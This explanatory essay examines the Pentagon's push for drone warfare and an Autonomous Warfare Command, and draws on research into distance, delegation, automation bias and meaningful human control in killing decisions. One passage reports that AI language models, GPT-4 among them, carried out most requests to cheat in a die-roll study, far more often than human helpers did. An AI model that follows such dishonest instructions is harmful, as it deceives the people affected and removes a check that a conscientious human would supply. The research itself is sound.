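On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would buy unmanned systems and help put them to use. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

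Owen West and Max Strasiser lead the team. West is a former Marine and energy trader who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They want robotics companies to work directly with combat units. In a 19 October letter, according to MeriTalk, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity and which it drops.

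Their memo of 30 November set four deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces, including instructions on careers in robotics;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and personnel;
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander;
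- by 1 October 2027, have the command ready for its first operations.

Congress could slow this down but probably can't stop it. The president can create a combatant command without new legislation, as long as he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. But the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require a law. As a fallback, the memo says the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

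The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with more limited purchasing powers. The House has no matching provision, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes signs that Rogers has doubts. Funding is also a problem. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from the reconciliation bill.

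Critics outside Congress object to creating a new command at all. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities argues that it would duplicate existing work. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute expects it to become a "sales team" for robots, and notes that Hegseth has said he wants fewer four-star officers. Supporters answer that each service now buys and uses drones in its own way, and that one command could set common standards. Both sides could be right, since a headquarters meant to spread robots quickly would have good reasons to standardise them and few reasons to recommend buying fewer.

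### Who chooses the targets?

Most of the attack drones delivered in 2026 appear to be remotely operated. The typical Drone Dominance machine is a quadcopter with a camera, and a pilot steers it into the target while watching the video. The Pentagon calls these drones "AI-enabled", which could mean that some are semi-autonomous, able to home in on a target the pilot has marked. There seems to be no public count of how many can do this.

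LUCAS is harder to classify. News reports often call it autonomous, and Airforce Technology's *US CENTCOM confirms first combat use of LUCAS drones* says it can operate autonomously. But the Pentagon would not class it as an autonomous weapon if someone enters the coordinates of a radar station and the drone flies there by itself, because a person has selected the target. It is unclear whether any LUCAS drone or sea drone has searched for and picked its own target. Some of the counter-drone systems may also choose their own targets, but these would be aircraft, not people.

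Larger numbers will make it more tempting to hand decisions over to software. A pilot can steer only one quadcopter at a time, so an army that wants to launch a thousand together needs either a thousand pilots or software that does most of the pilots' work. In 2023, experts told Bajak that people would inevitably end up only supervising, especially with swarms. The $4.5 billion request for collaborative autonomy fits that expectation, and so does an October 2026 Army order to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028.

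Jamming is another common argument for autonomy, because a drone that chooses its own target doesn't need a radio link. The results of the first Gauntlet suggest that this argument is weaker at short range. A person steered the winner, the Shrike 10 Fiber, the whole way, and it scored 99.3 out of 100, nearly 12 points more than the runner-up. The drone trails up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam.

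### Why the hurry?

Officials most often cite Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's budget, said drones and the defences against them now change within weeks, while normal military production takes years. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth says the lesson from Ukraine is that militaries need to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars. This is a sensible reading, but it is hard to reconcile with a target of millions of drones. If a drone is out of date within months, a large stockpile soon loses its value, and the military needs factories that can switch quickly to a new model.

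China was the stated reason for Replicator, and West still says that adversaries are expanding their drone forces at an alarming rate. The small quadcopters do little to meet that concern. A range of 15 kilometres is useful to troops in a trench, but most distances in a war over Taiwan would be far greater. Weapons like LUCAS fit the Pacific better, but the Pentagon has delivered far fewer of them.

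A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, according to the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz's *Američané okopírovali íránské šáhedy, teď s nimi vybombili ajatolláhy*, so the military could buy 57 LUCAS drones for the price of one. The drone's price advantage is smaller per pound of payload, at roughly $900 for LUCAS and $2,000 for the Tomahawk, because a Tomahawk's warhead weighs about 1,000 pounds. A slow propeller drone is also easier to shoot down. The drone is a bargain mainly when a small explosion is enough, or when the enemy has to use up expensive missiles to stop it. The United States also ran short of munitions in the war with Iran, which makes weapons that factories can produce quickly more attractive.

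### Weapons from the start

Most of the robots in the first expansion were unarmed, but Drone Dominance buys weapons. By August 2026 it had delivered nearly twice as many drones as the US inventory held in 2010.

However, the two counts measure different things. Soldiers could repair a PackBot and send it out again the next day, while a one-way attack drone flies a single mission, so a million of them would be more like a stock of artillery shells than a fleet of vehicles. Comparing the totals exaggerates the growth in robots at work on any given day, and it doesn't show how much larger a share of the new equipment is designed to kill.

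Soldiers in Iraq asked for robots themselves, but the current demand comes largely from the top. In a July 2025 memo, Hegseth told senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's "instinctive risk-aversion" on matters that included arming drones.

Project Agincourt plans to sort good machines from bad ones partly by how they perform in combat, much as the military did with its first ground robots in Iraq. But an attack drone that fails such a trial could kill the wrong people.

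## Does distance or delegation make killing easier?

The Army chaplain who worried about "blips on a screen" was claiming that soldiers kill more readily when they are far from the victim. Other critics worry that people will let a machine do things they would refuse to do themselves. Singer's question about going to war raises the further possibility that leaders and voters choose force more readily when few of their own soldiers could die.

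Any of these claims could be true without the others. A Reaper crew in Nevada is thousands of miles from its target but still decides when to fire. A soldier who switches on an automatic gun at the edge of his own camp is close to whoever it shoots, but he has delegated the choice of target to the gun. Strikes that are safe for US crews could tempt a president to use force even if every pilot agonised over every shot.

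### Moral buffers and moral disengagement

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, described the "moral buffer" in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) as the sense of distance from responsibility that a machine or its interface can give its user. It can come from physical remoteness, from a screen that makes the work feel like a game, or from a habit of treating the computer as if it had made the decision. One of her examples is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

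Cummings relates this to the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement. Bandura argued that people usually hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch this self-condemnation off. They can use mild words for the act, blame whoever gave the order, spread the responsibility over a group, ignore the harm, or think of the victim as less than human. Disengagement happens in a person's mind, whereas a moral buffer comes partly from the equipment. In the digger's case, an infrared blob labelled "target" that four people have cleared makes several of these methods easier, and a designer could change the label or show a sharper picture.

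Cummings's evidence about distance comes from Dave Grossman, a former Army officer who has written on the psychology of killing. Grossman reports many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none among people who fire from far away. But bomber and artillery crews also work in teams, under supervision, and often don't see the people they hit. Any of these could explain why they almost never refuse.

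### Experiments on distance

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, and the other person, called the "learner", was an actor. Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes four versions that differed in how close the learner was to the participant, with 40 participants in each.

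| Position of the learner | Participants who refused to go on to the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 35% |
| In another room, with audible protests | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 60% |
| In the same room, with the participant pressing his hand onto a metal plate | 70% |

Cummings compares 35 with 70 per cent and attributes the difference to whether the participant could see the learner. But the 70 per cent comes from the version in which the participant had to touch the learner, so sharing a room had a smaller, though still large, effect. Hearing the learner made almost no difference. A drone crew falls somewhere between these versions because it can see its victims but not hear them.

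Milgram's participants also had an experimenter beside them who insisted that they continue, so the results reflect obedience as much as distance. In a later questionnaire, more than four in ten reported at least some doubt that the shocks were real.

Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues studied killing itself in 2017, with ladybirds, which they chose because people like them. As Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes it, 317 students tried out a machine that supposedly ground up the insects. Each student received ten, in clear capsules, and had to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others watched and listened over a video link from another room. The students in the same room killed fewer. (The machine was a fake and harmed none of them.)

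Some of the remote students believed the machine was fairly near and others believed it was on the far side of the country, but this made no significant difference to how many they killed. Rutchick told CSUN Today that this surprised him (*It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance*, 2017). The result suggests that the number of miles matters much less than whether the victim is in the room.

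Rutchick's group has since repeated the experiment, with a weaker result. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 205 students. Those beside the machine killed an average of 6.4 of the ten insects and those in another room killed 7.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The remote students felt less bad about it, scoring 5.1 on a nine-point scale of negative feelings, against 5.9 for the others. The 2017 experiment had found a significant difference in killing but none in feelings.

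The new experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, so both results are compatible with a small effect on killing. Students who felt less bad killed more, but the researchers asked about feelings only afterwards, so the students may have felt less bad because they had got used to killing. The students were also crushing insects for a product test, with no enemy, orders or danger.

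*Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on another recent study, in which Federica Alfeo and colleagues asked people whether they would kill one person to save five in imagined scenarios. Participants were less willing when the victim seemed closer. This held even in a test with 46 people in which the action was always pulling a lever and only the apparent distance changed.

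Many philosophers think killing one to save five is sometimes right, so the people who felt further away did not necessarily make worse judgments. Similarly, an officer who feels less horror at killing the digger may be quicker to kill a farmer, but also quicker to stop someone planting a bomb.

### The mental health of drone crews

If distance switched off moral feelings altogether, drone crews should be fairly untroubled by their work. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 members of US Air Force Predator and Reaper crews, about half of those invited. Of these, 4.3 per cent had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with estimates of 10 to 18 per cent for troops returning from deployment.

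The 4.3 per cent rate is not much higher than the roughly 3.5 per cent of American adults who have PTSD in a given year, though critics of the "video game" picture of drone warfare often cite such figures. The two figures come from different methods, and crew members who ignored the survey may have been in better or worse mental health than those who answered. Crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week, or had spent over two years in the job, were more likely to meet the criteria.

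Other comparisons point in different directions:

- Otto and Webber found that one in twelve of 709 drone pilots had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011, about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft. But an earlier survey, also described in *Drone Personnel* (2017), put 5 per cent of drone pilots at high risk of PTSD, compared with 1 per cent of other pilots.
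- Among US Army drone operators, 8.2 per cent developed PTSD within two years, according to the review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*. Army crews often work in the war zone itself, so distance may not be a fair description of their job.
- Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, found that the average depression and anxiety scores of 41 Israeli operators were below the level for a diagnosis.

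Official records may miss some of the distress. Fewer than 1 per cent of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical files, far below the share who reported the symptoms in Chappelle and colleagues' anonymous survey. *A PlayStation mentality to killing* (2024) interviewed eleven scholars, soldiers and others who knew the work. They thought drone pilots were more likely to face stigma over such problems because they were so far from the battlefield.

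The symptoms' triggers are more informative than their frequency. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 crew members who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. Symptoms were more likely among those who had more often seen the enemy kill civilians or felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths. In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (2026), a study of about 375 drone personnel, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues likewise found that moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility. Tiredness and shift work alone would not produce that pattern. At least some crew members see the deaths as their own doing, which is part of moral engagement.

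This doesn't settle whether distance makes drone crews readier to fire. A pilot can suffer for years over a strike and still have ordered it more easily than a soldier on the spot would have. In an Air Force study by Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74 per cent of the pilots he interviewed had reacted emotionally to their first strike, but all of them had carried it out. Measuring restraint would require comparing how often drone crews and other forces decline to attack when the evidence is equally doubtful, which none of the studies of drone crews does.

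### Watching the same person for weeks

Long surveillance is the most likely reason that crews so far away can be so affected. A fast-jet pilot may see a target for only seconds, while a Reaper crew can follow one man for weeks, learn when he eats and who his children are, and stay overhead after the strike to see what it did. Chappelle and colleagues estimated that full-time crew members spent 30 to 50 hours a week exposed to live footage of war.

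*The Distance Paradox*, an article on Reaper crews in a Royal Air Force journal, describes this as a visual intimacy that makes targets human again. A former commander at the Nevada base where many of the crews work said more bluntly that "it's not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away". The US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander quotes him in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025).

The ladybird experiments fit this. In the 2026 version, students' sense of distance helped to explain how bad they felt. A crew that has watched a man play with his children may feel very close to him. But feeling close to him does not necessarily make the crew gentler, because they may come to hate him if they have watched him plant three bombs.

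The findings about Reaper crews may not apply to the weapons the Pentagon is now buying in bulk. A quadcopter pilot sees the target from very close, but perhaps only for the last minute. Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that a soldier's virtues still matter there, so even this brief contact may be enough for those virtues to have an effect. A one-way drone flying to coordinates that someone typed in may have no pilot watching. An autonomous weapon could kill a person nobody had looked at, which would make distance and delegation hard to separate.

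### Letting a machine do it

The best recent evidence on delegation concerns cheating rather than killing. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always claimed a six would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them and instructed it in one of three ways.

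| Who reported, and how the participant instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, with a rule for each number rolled | About 75% |
| A machine, with training examples that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, with a dial set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

This first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in nearly the same way. The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people cheat without admitting it to themselves. They can set a dial towards profit without saying anything dishonest, whereas writing a rule requires them to tell the machine to change a two to a six.

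The table probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and apparently only one counted as fully honest, so people who picked at random would have been counted as honest roughly 14 per cent of the time. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

The vagueness of the instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine carried them out. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from a machine than from a human helper. In a version about taxes, participants intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than human helpers, 83 per cent compared with 85.

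Machines and people differed much more in whether they carried out the instructions. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four AI language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban to the user's instructions worked best at stopping the models from cheating. The military equivalent would be an unlawful order that some soldiers would refuse but a machine would carry out unless its makers had prevented it.

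A die-roll game is still very different from war. Cheating could earn a player at most about 25 cents, nobody got hurt, and everyone knew that lying was wrong. Soldiers mostly kill because they think it is right, or at least their duty, and that difference could matter a great deal. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, found that seeing victims as less than human makes people readier to hurt them for gain, but not when they think the violence is justified. Vague instructions might similarly encourage fraud without encouraging killing.

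The closest parallel in war is probably a commander who wants a safe road and doesn't want to kill farmers, but would rather not know how many will die to keep it safe. If he watches the camera himself, he has to face the possibility of killing a farmer each time he sees someone digging. If he writes a target profile, he still has to specify who may be killed. If he could just tell a weapon to keep the road safe, he might get a result he would never have ordered. A weapon programmed with a fixed profile is closer to the rule-writing group, in which most people stayed honest. Future systems that take broad goals would be closer to the dial group.

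Some work is closer to the military case. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI system, although an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in morally difficult situations. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) fears that commanders will use such systems as an excuse to give up their own judgment, especially if they believe that hesitation means losing to China. On the evidence so far, delegation can weaken restraint when people don't have to spell out what they want, but nobody has shown this for killing.

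### The threshold for war

Experiments can provide more evidence about voters than about leaders. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), by the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, describes survey experiments that gave Americans accounts of possible military operations and varied how the United States would carry them out. People were more willing to support drone strikes than sending ground troops, though the effect depended on the circumstances.

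It is unclear how much of this is due to robots. Sending ground troops has other drawbacks, such as a long occupation, and a piloted jet is also fairly safe against an enemy without air defences. Comparing drones with piloted aircraft is therefore the better test of whether removing the pilot changes anything. People answering a survey about an imaginary strike also don't face retaliation.

The 2011 war in Libya suggests that low risk to US forces can make it easier for leaders to use force. US law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate that the bombing of Libya, in which Predators took part, did not count as hostilities, partly because US forces faced so little danger. Low risk thus helped the president avoid a vote, although most of the aircraft over Libya had pilots.

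High risk to troops doesn't reliably prevent wars, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. New drones also don't necessarily change a leader's options. When US forces first used LUCAS drones against Iran, they already had Tomahawk missiles, which put no pilot in danger. Low risk probably makes the public somewhat more willing to support force, and plausibly affects presidents too, but robots are only one of several ways to lower the risk.

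A lower threshold for using force could also do good. A government that will not risk its soldiers to stop a massacre abroad might agree to send drones. The objection to low-risk force is strongest when leaders are already too ready to fight, and people who think democracies usually intervene too late may welcome a lower threshold.

### Sparing soldiers moral injury

Moral injury is lasting damage to the conscience of someone who has done, witnessed or failed to prevent something they believe is wrong. It overlaps with PTSD, but typically involves shame, guilt and a loss of trust more than the fear typical of PTSD. It can contribute to drug abuse and suicide.

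Some writers see this as a reason to automate. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, reasons that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. Alexander writes that Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar go further and consider it an ethical duty to use the machines for this reason. The argument is strong because a country owes some protection to the nineteen-year-olds it sends to kill, and moral injury can harm them as much as losing a leg.

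Alexander doubts that the machines would protect them. A company commander often feels responsible for what his Marines do out of his sight, and a person who launches an autonomous weapon may feel the same about its victims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams: a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Alexander also notes that bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them, so soldiers may not regard an autonomous weapon as a mere tool. Galliott himself has suggested that losing control over a killing could injure an operator too. All of this is conjecture for now, because researchers have studied only the crews of remotely operated aircraft.

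If autonomous weapons spare soldiers the moral burden of killing because soldiers no longer feel responsible for it, then the critics are right that automation weakens moral engagement. If soldiers still feel responsible, that worry is weaker, but so is the case that the weapons protect them. Scharre recognizes this difficulty and asks what sort of people we would be if we handed the moral burden of war to machines.

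Preventing mistaken killings spares operators guilt without making them less careful. If an operator waits ten minutes and sees that a man digging is opening an irrigation ditch, he doesn't kill a farmer and has no death to feel guilty about. If he fires and never learns that the man was a farmer, he may also sleep well, but he will have no reason to be more careful the next night.

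## Does a person who approves a machine's choice still judge it?

A rule that a person must approve every strike doesn't ensure that the person thinks about the decision. An approval is a judgment only if the officer would have refused had the facts been different. An officer who would have approved a strike on anyone the software marked hasn't judged the target, even though the log will record a human decision.

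Conscientious people can approve a machine's choice without judging it. They may trust the software too much, or lack the time or information to disagree with it. After enough years of using it, they may also lose the ability to decide without it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can lead an officer to act on a wrong alert, such as the label "probable bomb-planting" on a man whose irrigation ditch is visible in the video. It can also lead an officer to miss something the software didn't mark, such as a house thirty metres away where people may be asleep. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace two fatal Patriot missile accidents in 2003 partly to a habit of relying on automatic settings.

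More reliable software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If 98 alerts in 100 are right, an officer who checks them all mostly confirms what the screen already showed, and may have stopped looking closely by the time a wrong one appears.

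People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

### Experiments with machine advisers

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their judgment about a target. Participants flew a simulated drone to twelve destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. They did not know that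 the robot disagreed with them at random half the time.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about killing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

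Accuracy fell because most of the participants' first answers had been right. The robot had told everyone that it could be wrong. Its appearance mattered little, as participants changed 65 per cent of their answers when the machine responded in a text box and 68 per cent when it was a talking humanoid. They still showed some restraint, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

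Deferring to the robot wasn't foolish, since participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers and never learned who had been right. Those in the online experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But remembering symbols is very different from real targeting, and the participants were not trained analysts. There was no human adviser for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect was ordinary deference to a colleague.

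Horowitz and Kahn compared responses to human and AI advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

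Overall, people switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, which may be why it looks low beside Holbrook's results. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, people switched in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell with people's background in AI (their knowledge, familiarity and experience). The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The differences are modest, though, and only 25 people in the survey answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also not always a mistake, since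 the average participant got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, little better than guessing, and had good reason to want help.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, it misled the cadets 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

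The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the cadets' total of 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they had an AI adviser, whether or not it contradicted them. So the 45 per cent probably includes many rounds in which participants had the right answer, the AI agreed, and they kept it.

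In all these experiments, the machine advised people on a question of fact. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues tested advice on a moral question in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025). For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and the rest with a human one. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war.

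When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have happened anyway. Still, the cadets' views on how much a civilian's life should count were easy to change, whether the adviser was a robot or a person.

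### How many minutes for each target?

Suppose software proposes 400 targets a day. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can review them all in 2.2 hours. At 30 minutes per target, the review takes 200 hours, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with only five reviewers in effect limits each review to an average of six minutes, even if its policy requires careful judgment.

| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Time per target at 400 a day | Time per target at 1,000 a day |
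|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 12 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 25 | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |

These numbers are realistic. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

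According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with twenty people instead of more than 2,000. If all twenty only reviewed targets, they would have 24 minutes for each of 400, but they also have other work.

Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports a bolder claim by Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven. He said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. At twelve hours a day, that person would have spent about five minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people presumably checked the targets too.

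Reviewers can study some targets in advance. Analysts may have months to examine a missile factory, and many of the first day's targets in Iran were probably on lists before the war. But the digger may be gone within the hour, and hiring more reviewers won't change that.

Time is also of little use without information, because an officer who has half an hour but sees only the software's summary can do little more than reread it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. During the raid, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

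The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge whether the people in it were a threat while most US surveillance was pointed at the compound.

Faster software saves lives in some tasks. Brennan reports that AI cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to US aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. But a commander can use the time saved to check each target or to strike more of them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

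### Lavender

The best-known allegation that people approved a machine's choices without judging them concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Lavender was a decision-support system, meaning that it gave people information about suspected militants but did not fire weapons.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used the system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans for assassination, with little human oversight. UPI (2024) gives the number as 37,000. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), a source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was male. The reporting also claimed that the military tolerated an error rate of about 10 per cent, according to RUSI's *The Israel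 Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. The Conversation describes another system that reportedly alerted the military when marked people came home, often to their families.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake, and checking that a target was male would not have caught the errors that involved men.

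The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. IDF rules require an analyst to assess each target independently and an intelligence officer to approve the result. A commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

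The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while Abraham's anonymous sources describe what they say officers did. An army can require an independent assessment of every target even if some officers spend only 20 seconds on each one.

Accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. The Jerusalem Post relays a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with the systems said that Lavender scored how likely each person was to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. A program that scores people this way is more than a database. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

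Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If they are right, the important moral decision was choosing that threshold, much like deciding that software should raise an alert about the digger at 80 per cent.

There seems to be no public record of how long the reviews took, how many names officers rejected, how often Lavender was wrong, or how many strikes began with one of its suggestions. The rejection rate would be especially useful for telling whether officers were judging the names. If they rejected one in ten, many probably were, but a rate near zero would mean that either Lavender was extremely accurate or the approvals were a formality.

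### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warns that years of this work could lead to "moral deskilling" among soldiers, in which a profession loses its moral skills, or stops valuing them, because machines have taken over the tasks that exercised them. She thinks the risk remains serious even with a human on the loop. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, likewise argues that soldiers acquire military virtues through repetition on the job, so those virtues would fade if autonomous weapons did the job instead.

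A lieutenant who has watched fifty people dig beside roads, and sent patrols to question some of them, learns what digging for irrigation looks like and how easy it is to be wrong. A successor who has only cleared a program's alerts may become a captain without learning either, and may then have to supervise the program when it fails.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by damaging individual character. For example, if an army closes the office that investigated doubtful targets, even conscientious officers can't call on it. Vallor, in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), writes that technology could also strengthen moral skills, but that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this. An army could, for instance, use recordings of difficult cases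 to give young officers far more practice than they would get in any war.

The evidence for deskilling is thin. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and the errors spread to ambiguous cases. This shows that people can adopt a machine's biases, but not that they lose a moral skill over a career. Testing that would require following officers for years, which nobody appears to have done.

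### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want international law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, partly to exclude arrangements in which a person just presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt. Advocates typically say that the weapon must be predictable, its user must understand both the weapon and the situation and have time to think and intervene, and someone must be accountable for the result.

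The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions. First, the system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge of it. A weapon that can't recognise a surrender would fail this condition. Second, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does. An officer who approves alerts without knowing how the software produces them would not meet this requirement.

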